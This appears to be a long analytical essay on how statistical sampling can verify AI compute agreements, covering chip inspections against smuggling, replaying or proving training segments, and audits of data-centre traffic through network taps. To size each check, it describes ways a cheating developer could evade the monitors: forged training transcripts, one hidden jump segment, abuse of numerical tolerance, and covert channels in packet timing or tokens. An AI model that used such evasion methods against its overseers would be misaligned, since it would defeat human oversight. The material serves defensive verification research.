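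A run at the 2026 frontier would probably be much larger than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Using a tenth of those for one 100-day run would take 17 million chip-days, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at full speed. With H set at that level, the verifier would need fewer than 900 inspections a year worldwide, which is less than a year's work for one inspector.

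Chip sampling requires few inspections if the rule applies only to the largest runs of the day, and the number stays low if the threshold rises with the world's stock of chips. A fixed threshold would require more inspections as the stock grows. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite a projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. Even if those were no faster than H100s, a 10²⁵ threshold would require about 1.5 million inspections a year. As Shavit notes, better algorithms add to the difficulty because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so the threshold would have to fall.

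An agreement might also cover only one country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips China uses remotely. Sampling a stock of that size would take about 21,000 inspections a year at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2,100 at 10²⁶. ChinaTalk is confident of its estimate only to within an order of magnitude, so the verifier would need a register of chips before setting the number of inspections.

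These updates simplify by treating every H100-equivalent as an H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Shavit uses 16-bit speeds, and the ratio between the two varies by chip. Real stocks also mix fast and slow chips. If the verifier were equally likely to select any chip, a prover could put a forbidden run on its fastest chips and expose fewer of them to inspection. The verifier can remove that advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed.

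### Sampling rates in plans against smuggling

Sampling can also reveal whether chips have left the country where they are supposed to be. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), keep a register of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample.

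Their formula is simpler than Shavit's because a missing chip is evidence of smuggling whether or not it holds a snapshot. If N chips out of a stock of S have been smuggled, the number of inspections needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − N/S). With 10,000 chips smuggled out of a million, and p again at 0.9, BIS would need 229 inspections. To reach 90% confidence in every six-month period, it would need about 460 a year, which the paper rounds to one chip in 2,000.

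In Shavit's Chinchilla-280B example, the verifier inspects one chip in 130 each year, about 15 times the CNAS rate. The difference comes almost entirely from the size of the violation. Ten thousand chips missing for six months amount to 1.8 million chip-days, while a Chinchilla-280B run takes only 115,000. Training Shavit's trillion-weight model takes 1.5 million chip-days, and catching that run requires inspecting about one chip in 1,700, close to the CNAS rate.

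Shavit's higher rate of 0.77% would be more disruptive. CNAS argues that inspections would be a minor nuisance because data centres already replace about 5% of their chips each year, or 100 in every 2,000. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a much lower replacement rate of 0.45%, from a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. One inspection per 2,000 chips would still be only a ninth of that rate, but at Shavit's rate inspectors would remove more chips than data centres replace because of hardware failures.

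Money is less of an obstacle. CNAS estimates that its programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, because most of the cost is staff and equipment and each extra inspection adds only $200. At the same unit costs, with one employee at $300,000 a year for every 1,000 chips inspected, the 131,000 inspections in the table above would cost about $65 million a year. This estimate excludes the cost of checking training transcripts, and CNAS allows less than ten minutes of staff time per chip, which may be too little to search thoroughly for tampering. For comparison, Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS for 2027.

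Smuggling has since grown so large that even a small sample would probably have revealed it. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. If 100,000 chips were missing from a register of 10 million, the 2,300 inspections planned for each half-year would find 23 of them on average. But inspectors need a register to sample from, and Avellar and Grunewald were still recommending that BIS create one in 2026.

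They suggest that BIS draw serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline is meant to be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from another country. In their instructions for the programme, they don't set the number of chips to request, but they would start in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. CNAS likewise favours checking risky buyers more often and trusted ones less. This requires fewer inspections, but it gives smugglers a reason to buy through a trusted company.

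Other proposals are vaguer about numbers. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of chips in a data centre and examine them for tampering, wherever sampling gives a high probability of detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes testing "a small number" of newly made chips to confirm that they match the agreed design. A handful might be enough for that purpose, because a bad design would affect every chip in a batch. Detecting tampering may take a larger sample, because a prover could tamper with just the few hundred chips it needs for one run.

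All these calculations depend on the inspector recognising a revealing chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and staged dummy servers for inspectors to find. The dummies didn't work, but they carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to pass for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

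Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and examine the stickers for tampering. They also suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, which is slower but harder to fake. The extra time may be worth it, because if inspectors recognised only half of the revealing chips they examined, the verifier would need twice as many inspections to reach the same detection probability. No number of inspections would catch a forgery that inspectors could never recognise.

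## How many training segments to recompute

Inspecting a chip shows which weights it held, but not how the prover produced them. To learn that, the verifier relies on the training transcript that the prover submits with each weight snapshot. The prover may have forged the transcript so that it ends at the right weights but understates the compute used or misstates the data. The verifier can test for this by recomputing some segments of the run.

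### How a partial replay works

During the run, the prover saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. The prover also records the data and settings used in each segment, and commits to the checkpoints and records by giving the verifier their hashes. The verifier then picks some segments at random. For each one, it checks the records against the hashes, loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the same data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so if all the segments are genuine, the whole run is too.

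Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this procedure in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over stolen models and to check outsourced training. They also test the starting weights, because a thief could present a finished model as a lucky random start and add a few genuine training steps. Random starting weights follow a known statistical distribution, which training soon disturbs. In their experiments, one image classifier failed the test after seven steps on average, and a larger one after a single step. A prover that starts from an existing model must also supply a transcript for that model.

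### Why training is hard to repeat exactly

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

This is a smaller problem for inference, where the weights stay fixed and a verifier can replay each answer separately. Cankaya's companion paper proposes replaying inference bit for bit. In training, every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a rounding difference carries over into all later steps. Most large runs also adjust the weights with an optimiser that keeps running averages of past adjustments. A replay needs those averages too, and with the common optimiser AdamW they take up twice as much space as the weights.

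Jia and colleagues measured how far a replay's weights drift from the original's, as a percentage of the distance between the weights of two models trained independently on the same data. When they replayed a single step of a small image classifier's training, the error was about 0.1%. When they replayed the whole run of 78,000 steps, it was about 96%, even though they used the same starting weights and the same data in the same order.

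They then switched on the software libraries' settings for repeatable arithmetic. The error for the whole run fell to about 57%, but training became much slower and the model lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. With a larger classifier, the settings didn't reduce the error.

In 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, reported exactly repeatable training of a language model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. They fixed the order of additions within each chip and between chips, which made training 1.6% to 8.2% slower. Large runs often also split single matrix multiplications between chips, and repeatability is still a problem there. The available settings for making those sums repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose new software but haven't yet built it.

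When exact repetition isn't possible, the verifier has to accept small differences, and a cheater can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the verifier tolerated an error at each step of 0.1% of Jia's yardstick, the distance between two unrelated models. A prover that pushed the weights that far in the same direction at every step could, in principle, cover the whole distance in about 1,000 steps without failing a check. This ignores the effect of ordinary training, which might counteract the push or add to it. Longer segments need a larger tolerance, because more rounding error builds up before the comparison.

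### Choosing segments by suspicion

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment and recomputes the segments with the largest movements in each epoch (one pass through the training data), rather than choosing segments at random. Genuine training tends to move the weights in small steps, whereas a forger who wants to reach a particular model with little computation may have to make a sudden jump. Checking only the largest movements also reduces the verifier's computation.

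Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied how to check which data the prover had used. One of their tests relies on the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just seen, so it does better on those examples than it otherwise would. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the prover claims to have just used, the claim is suspect. Choi and colleagues also have the prover commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training. This prevents the prover from picking those choices afterwards to suit a false record. In their experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack known at the time in the Proof-of-Learning literature.

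*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to forge the early proofs with little compute, and it lists making such proofs robust as an unsolved problem. A fixed rule for choosing segments is a weakness. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a cheater who knows which segments will look suspicious can design the forgery around them. If segments are drawn at random, the cheater can't predict which ones will be checked.

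### The chance of catching a false segment

Let π be the share of segments that the verifier recomputes, and k the number of false ones. By the same reasoning as in the earlier example with 1,000 items, the chance that at least one false segment is in the sample is approximately

p = 1 − (1 − π)^k

If the verifier recomputes 1% of the segments, it has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one of 300 false segments, but only a 1% chance of catching a single false segment.

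The table gives the share of segments that the verifier needs to recompute.

| False segments | Share to recompute for p = 90% | Share to recompute for p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 21% | 37% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.46% |

The number of segments to recompute depends on the smallest falsification that matters. If every violation falsifies at least 1% of the transcript, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of catching it, whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million. If a violation can consist of one false segment, the verifier has to recompute nearly every segment.

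One false segment may be enough to hide a great deal of training. Suppose a prover trains a model far beyond the permitted limit and then writes a transcript for a shorter run. The first and last parts of the transcript record genuine training, and the last part ends at the real model's weights. A single segment between them hides all the excess computing by jumping from the weights at the end of the first part to the weights at the start of the last. A verifier who recomputes a random 1% of segments would miss that one 99% of the time.

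Jia's rule is good at finding this kind of forgery, since the jump would probably be the largest movement in the transcript. The prover could hide the jump by splitting it into many small movements, but each of those would be another false segment. If hiding it took 300 segments, a 1% random sample would catch the forgery 95% of the time. A verifier therefore has reason to recompute both the largest movements and a random share of the rest. This combination still fails against a prover that can keep each small movement within the tolerance.

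### AFTUNE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a customer's data. The prover is a cloud company and the verifier is its customer. The company won't reveal its weights, so the recomputing happens on its own premises in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter.

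The sealed memory in the tests was 16 gigabytes, too small to hold a complete training step of a large language model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run by layer as well as by time. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and a typical block covers four of them for eight training steps. The company stores and hashes the numbers that pass into and out of each block, along with the weights and optimiser averages at the block's start and end. The verifier can then recompute any block separately.

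The company calculates the hashes itself, so only the recomputation can establish that the records were right. Each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, so the blocks can be checked against one another back to two fixed points, the customer's own data and a hash of the original model that the company published before the contract. A regulator checking a company's own training run would have neither and would need other evidence to start from.

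The verifier can choose its sample according to the violation it fears:

- A few random blocks are enough to catch a company that skips much of the training.
- Poisoned data enter the run at the first layers, so a verifier worried about them can check only the blocks there.
- If the company may have swapped the whole model, one block from each step will do.

The verifier keeps its choice secret and preferably waits until training has finished before it starts recomputing. If it starts earlier, the company can watch when the sealed processor is busy and may learn something about how the verifier samples. In that case, the paper recommends changing the sampling strategy often.

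The table shows calculated detection probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, trained on 2,048 examples with blocks of the size described above.

| Violation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
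| Poisoning 10% of the data | 10%, all from the first layers | 97.8% |
| Altering 20% of the weights at one step | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The 10% in the fourth row seems to be a share of all the blocks in the run. Only 16 blocks cover the first layers, and the poisoned data could fit into two of them. To have about a 97.8% chance of finding at least one of those two, the verifier would have to check 13 of the 16. Targeting halves the work compared with the random sample in the third row and detects far more, but the verifier has to check most of the places where this violation could be. In the last row there is only one false block, so checking half of the blocks finds it half of the time.

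Smaller blocks improve these odds because the same violation falsifies more of them. They also require more hashing and storage during training. AFTUNE made training 18% to 36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights, depending on block size. These tests used a simple optimiser. With AdamW, the slowdown for Llama-3.1-8B at the middle block size rose from 21% to 33%. These slowdowns are all well above the 1% overhead that Shavit thought would be easy to accept, although the relative slowdown falls as models get larger.

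Storage would be a bigger obstacle for a long run. At the middle block size, the records for 2,048 examples took up 146 gigabytes, or about 71 megabytes per example. A billion examples would need about 71 million gigabytes at that rate.

Recomputing is slow as well, because the sealed environment runs on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. Recomputing one block took 48 seconds, while the original training took only 63 seconds in total. Checking 5% of the blocks one after another would take about five minutes, several times as long as the training. The verifier can check many blocks at once on separate processors, without occupying the AI chips, but checking 5% of the blocks still takes more than 5% of the original training time.

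AFTUNE tolerates small numerical differences, which a cheater might exploit. To test this, AFTUNE searched for the smallest changes to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model misclassify a chosen example. The changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. This is good evidence that a cheater couldn't hide either attack within this tolerance, but the experiment didn't test whether a prover could disguise a different training run.

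### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover could use one to show that it had carried out a training step correctly while keeping its data, weights and code secret. The usual objection is that this takes too much computing. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run this way would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself.

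Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that sampling can remove nearly all of this overhead. In their design, the prover repeats a challenged step on its ordinary AI chips and feeds the intermediate results into the proof. The proof shows that these results match the earlier commitments, and that a random selection of them follows from the calculation the prover declared.

Before training, the prover commits to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights by publishing a single hash of them. During training, it hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step and links the hashes in a chain. The verifier's devices record and hash the traffic between the servers. Without that independent record, the prover could commit to a consistent account of a run that never took place.

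The verifier samples at several levels. Before the main training run, it picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the prover must carry out one complete training step on them and prove it. This links the declared design to an actual computation. Later, the verifier picks a step, then one of the tables of numbers produced in that step, and then 4,605 random entries in that table. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰.

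That very small number applies to one table in a step that the verifier has already chosen. The chance of choosing a falsified step still follows the formula above. If the prover has falsified one step and the verifier challenges 1% of all steps, the prover escapes detection 99 times in 100, however thoroughly the verifier checks the steps it challenges.

Because training in this design is exactly repeatable, the prover can regenerate numbers on demand and store mostly hashes, whereas AFTUNE has to store the numbers at the edges of its blocks. The prover still needs the weights at the start of each challenged step. For a model with 405 billion weights, one copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, and the proposal is to keep the last 100 copies, or 81 terabytes. With only those copies kept, the verifier must either issue its challenges during the run or let the prover rebuild older weights from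 occasional checkpoints. The verifier draws the sample only after it has signed and frozen the relevant part of the hash chain.

All this would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that is the 1.6% to 8.2% for making the arithmetic repeatable, a figure based on measurements of a much smaller model. The cost could be higher for models that handle long texts, because one part of the calculation, the backward pass through the attention layers, becomes 23% to 82% slower when it has to be repeatable, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Hashing adds another 0.5% to 1.5%, but this assumes better software than the version tested, which added 1.6% to 3.3%.

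So far, only argument supports the central part of the design. It needs a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights. Earlier systems have produced such proofs, some for networks with tens of millions of weights or more, but they first convert the calculation into exact arithmetic, which the chips don't use. Nobody has yet proved backpropagation in the chips' own rounded arithmetic for a network with even a million weights. The paper calls this the riskiest step in its plan and accepts that failure would require redesigning the protocol. It lists 13 open problems and says a working version could be ready in about three years.

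The design also doesn't yet cover much of current practice, including reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text. "Possible" in the paper's title is therefore a forecast. The measurements support the claim that making training repeatable can add little overhead in some configurations, which would help any scheme based on replay.

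### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues instead choose a sampling rate that makes forgery unprofitable, without trying to catch every case. Their setting is a blockchain where provers earn a reward for training a model, but the argument would apply to any paid training job.

Suppose a job costs M to do honestly and pays R, which is more than M. A prover that fakes a share y of the training stages saves yM. The verifier recomputes one random stage and withholds the payment if that stage was faked, which happens with probability y, so the prover's expected loss is yR. Because R is larger than M, faking any share earns the prover less on average than doing the job honestly. If R is twice M, faking a tenth of the stages saves 0.1M and loses 0.2M on average.

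One check is enough in this simple case, but the full scheme needs more for two reasons. First, provers may be racing one another for the reward, so faking some stages also improves a prover's chance of finishing first. Second, a check catches a false stage only half of the time, because of how the scheme keeps verifiers honest. If hardly anyone cheats, a paid verifier can save effort by approving everything without checking it. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the prover train some stages with one of two alternative random seeds, and they pay verifiers for identifying which seed it used. A cheater can pass off a false stage as one of these stages, with an even chance of escaping detection.

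For a run of T stages with no penalty beyond the lost payment, they prove that this many checks are enough, provided that speed doesn't matter too much in the race:

checks ≥ 2 × ln(T × R/M) ÷ κ

Here κ is the chance that checking a false stage exposes it. If κ is one half and the payment is twice the cost, the verifier needs 31 checks for a run of 1,000 stages and 59 for a run of a million, so the share of stages checked falls from about 3% to less than 0.01%. If a caught prover also forfeits a deposit as large as the payment, and there is no race, two checks are enough for a run of any length.

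Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image classifiers, with 1,000 stages and five verifiers. When each verifier checked 50 stages, the verifiers caught nearly all the partial forgeries in the test. Checking took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 30% for all five combined. With ten checks or more, a prover lost money unless it had done at least 90% of the work honestly.

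These rates are so low because a prover gains less from a smaller forgery. In the example with 31 checks, a prover that fakes a single stage gets caught less than 2% of the time, but it saves only a thousandth of the cost, and its expected loss is about 31 times that saving. The smallest forgery no longer determines the rate, because it isn't worth committing.

The result assumes that the prover cares only about the payment and the cost of computing, that faking one stage doesn't make later ones more expensive, and that a prover that fails gets nothing. It also assumes that an honest prover always passes. This requires replays to match almost exactly, so the scheme prescribes the random seeds.

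Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a prover might have an outside interest in producing the wrong model, but they leave most of that problem to future work. A government hiding a forbidden training run has such an interest because it wants the model rather than the payment, and it may keep the model after being caught. If it could hide the excess training in one false segment out of a million, two checks that each detect a false segment half of the time would catch it about once in a million attempts.

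## How many data-centre records to replay or prove

Recomputing segments works only on training that the prover admits to. A prover could declare that a data centre does only inference and secretly train there. Several proposals from 2026 would detect this by recording everything that enters and leaves the data centre. The verifier holds the records only as commitments and audits a random sample of them afterwards. If every sampled record is either a prompt going in or a permitted model's answer coming out, then little of the recorded traffic is likely to be anything else.

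Cankaya describes such a system from end to end. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is running a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. He reasons that a system able to catch this could also catch secret training, provided the verifier replays the sampled work and can account for the traffic that work produced.

### What the taps record

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, usually without disrupting it. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use such taps. In Cankaya's system, the chips of an inference data centre could sit in groups of a few hundred, with a tap on every cable that connects a group to the outside. These cables carry the prompts and answers. The much faster network between the chips in a group is not tapped.

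Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps inside the data centre are harder because the traffic there is much heavier.

The tap divides the traffic into batches of packets, hashes each batch and sends the hashes to the verifier. It runs no software and can't distinguish a prompt from a file download, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. A glass splitter gives the prover an identical copy of the outgoing signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaking. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so both sides record when each hash arrives.

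The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, in which it claims what each range of hashes represents, such as the answer to a certain request or a file transfer. The verifier should sample from the hashes rather than the manifest, because the prover could keep incriminating traffic from being sampled by leaving it off the manifest.

Storing the records could be a burden. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, services that stream their answers wrap each token (a word or part of a word) in about 200 bytes of packaging. If a large operator answered 17 billion requests a day with 500 tokens each, the packaging alone would take up 1.7 million gigabytes of storage a day, unless the prover compressed it or could regenerate it exactly.

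A cheater might also hide information in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting* proposes a gateway that evens out the timing and overwrites the unused parts with random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together. Chips can also leak information through radio waves and power lines. Cankaya thinks that keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That may be enough, since smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte weights at one kilobit per second would take about 250 years.

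### From a challenge to a verdict

The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an audit room inside the prover's site. The prover has to supply the traffic behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and anything else the replay requires, including the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed together. During inference, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so it is the one extra number the prover has to log for each pass through the model.

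The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the work was permitted. Replay needs powerful chips that the verifier may not trust. The verifier's own small computer therefore gives these chips the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, so that a corrupted chip cannot copy it. The clusters compare their results and release only what they agree on. If they find no problem, this may be just the list of challenged hashes.

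A prover fails outright if it can't produce traffic matching a challenged hash. If a replay gives a different answer, the cause may be a technical fault, so Cankaya calls for an investigation. He also calls for one when the clusters disagree.

The verifier can return to old records for as long as both sides keep them. It can draw a larger sample if it becomes suspicious, or use better software than it had at the time. A cheater therefore has to fool future auditors as well as present ones.

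Cankaya presents the system as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Parts of it are closer to practical use. Amodo, the engineering firm that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot compares outputs statistically rather than requiring an exact match.

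### Three divided by the number of checks

Suppose that a fraction x of the records would reveal a violation. The chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − x)ⁿ. After n clean checks, the verifier wants to know how large x could be before such a clean result would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the limit is where

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so

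x ≈ 3/n

So n clean checks put the violation fraction below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% means that if the true fraction were above 3/n, a clean audit would occur less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the prover is 95% likely to be honest, which would also depend on what the verifier had reason to believe beforehand. If checks detected only half of the revealing records, the bound would double to 6/n.

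Cankaya's appendix gives these figures:

| Clean checks | Violation fraction ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% violation | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | Nearly 100% | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre. Cankaya concludes that the computing needed to reach a given confidence doesn't grow with the amount of computing monitored, and that an audit becomes useful once the verifier can run hundreds to thousands of checks.

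At those numbers, even zero-knowledge proofs might be practical. Cankaya bases his estimate on zkLLM, a proof system for language models. It took 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights, so a chip could make about 108 such proofs a day. He considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of the chips, or 0.05% of the fleet, were used only for proofs, they would make about 11,000 a day. If no proof failed, one could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

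For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, so the same bound would require 1,000 chips. This assumes that the computation per proof keeps rising with the square root of model size, as it did for the much smaller models that zkLLM's developers measured.

### What a small fraction hides

Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is nearly 5 million. The table uses Cankaya's figures for the smaller model, and its last column is the fraction multiplied by the number of daily requests.

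| Chips making proofs | Proofs a day | Share of requests checked | Violation fraction ruled out | Requests in that fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 in 160 million | 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1 in 16 million | 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 11,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.0028% | 480,000 |

If there are N records and the verifier checks n of them, the number of violations that might escape is 3/n × N, or 3 divided by the sampling rate. The fraction that might escape is 3/n, which depends only on the number of checks. If the fleet's traffic doubled and the verifier still made 11,000 checks a day, the bound would therefore stay at 0.028%, but twice as many forbidden requests could escape because the sampling rate would have halved. Cankaya's conclusion about how much checking is needed for confidence is correct for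 fractions but not for absolute amounts.

By the same formula, 30 clean days of checks, about 320,000 in total, lower the bound to about 0.0009%. The fleet has answered 510 billion requests in that time, so the bound still allows nearly 5 million violations, but that is now the limit for the whole month. A prover that sent 5 million forbidden requests every day would almost certainly be caught within a week.

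Whether 5 million requests matter depends on the rule. At 2,048 tokens each, they come to about 10 billion tokens, which is plenty for an influence campaign or for planning a cyberattack. They are much less useful for training. If every request took the same amount of computing, they would make up 0.028% of the fleet's daily work, equal to 56 chips running for a day. Even if those chips were H100s running at full speed, they would do less than a sixtieth of the computing it took to train GPT-3.

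But a cheater wouldn't choose average requests. One record could represent hours of computing, and a hidden job might run for weeks but send out only one short message, leaving the verifier very few hashes to sample. *Fingerprinting* acknowledges that taps at the boundary don't directly prevent hidden work, and aims to stop the prover from getting the results out.

Cankaya would supplement the taps with resource accounting, which compares the work accounted for in the records with the work the chips could have done. This comparison is less precise for inference, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. A large gap may therefore not be a sign of hidden work.

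He also suggests checking what is in the chips' memory. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers and asks for some of them back, with a deadline too short for the prover to fetch them from elsewhere. If the random numbers fill the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. In an early test by Amodo, wiping a rack this way took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Keeping the solid-state drives outside the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes.

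### Sampling rates for Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, includes refitting data centres so they can do only inference. The follow-up to *Plan A* on further work says parts of this are in progress but much remains to be done.

In July 2026, a self-described non-expert estimated how much the plan's verification methods could slow training on monitored chips. The assessment's target is a thousandfold slowdown. Slowing the monitored chips further would achieve little, since about 0.1% of the world's computing power might escape monitoring anyway.

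For replay, the assessment assumes a server with 1% of the data centre's computing power. Replaying a computation there takes ten times as much computing as the original, because the server has to imitate the prover's chips. The server can therefore replay 0.1% of the work, or one computation in 1,000, so the prover can run about 1,000 illicit computations, on average, before one is caught. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 is caught, and a 5% chance that none of the first 3,000 is.

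A successful replay proves that a certain program produced the recorded output, but not that the program wasn't training a model. The verifier's machines could read the program, but its author may have disguised its purpose, and no procedure can classify every possible program correctly. Plan A would avoid this problem by permitting only approved inference programs and weights, which the verifier can check against a list.

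A replay server that the verifier trusts also puts the prover's secrets at risk. At kilobits per second, stealing a large model would take far too long, but an algorithmic idea or a customer's message may take up only a few kilobytes. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this risk by letting the prover keep all its data.

In the assessment's own experiments, on tiny models, proving a computation took over a million times as long as running it. At that rate, 0.1% of the data centre's computing power would be enough to prove one token in a billion. The prover could then include about a billion false tokens before it should expect to be caught. The assessment at first called this harmless, since a billion tokens can carry only a few gigabytes of hidden information.

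The assessment later raised that figure. With each token, a model also produces intermediate values that it reuses for the rest of the text. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these take up perhaps 30 kilobytes per token. If they also cross the tap, a billion false tokens could carry about 30 terabytes. The assessment still considered this tolerable, but it is more than the 10 to 20 terabytes needed to store Kimi K3's weights and optimiser averages in the middle of training. A verifier using this method would need to keep the intermediate values inside each group of chips.

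One reply to the assessment, citing experts on zero-knowledge proofs, argued that a million is far too low. A token depends on all the text before it, so the proof would have to cover every earlier token as well. With an average of 10,000 tokens of context, that adds four orders of magnitude to the computation needed. The assessment's author answered that the prover could commit to the intermediate values of the earlier tokens, then prove only the step from those values to the new token. That seems sound in principle, because a false value would be a false output of an earlier step, which the verifier might also pick to check. However, the prover would have to hash many more numbers.

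The dispute matters because, if the context has to be proved, the same budget allows only one draw in every 10 trillion tokens. Each draw would cover a whole conversation, so single false tokens scattered among honest conversations would be no harder to catch than before. But a cheater who falsified entire conversations could get about 10 trillion tokens past the checks.

Cankaya's estimate already includes the context, since each of his proofs covers a full sequence of 2,048 tokens. A chip would normally run that sequence in less than a second, so zkLLM's proof takes some thousands of times as long as the original run, well below a million. The ratio is this low partly because zkLLM works with whole numbers, whereas the chips round fractions, so its proofs match the chips' results only approximately. In the assessment's tests, whole-number proofs took about a tenth as much computation as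 exact ones, but the mismatch typically let a cheater hide about 0.3 bits in every token.

Both estimates depend on checking only a tiny share of the work, as does the plan in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* to prove randomly chosen training steps. They also depend on the proof software being correct, and faults in earlier systems have let provers prove false statements without anyone noticing.

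### Limiting the size of each piece

The sampling rate limits how many false records can escape detection, and the verifier can make those records less useful by limiting what each one may contain. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) bases a test for inference on this idea. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs, with limits on the size of each input, the size of each output, and the amount of computing used to get from one to the other. The verifier checks only these limits, so it doesn't need to read the prover's code or decide what the code is for.

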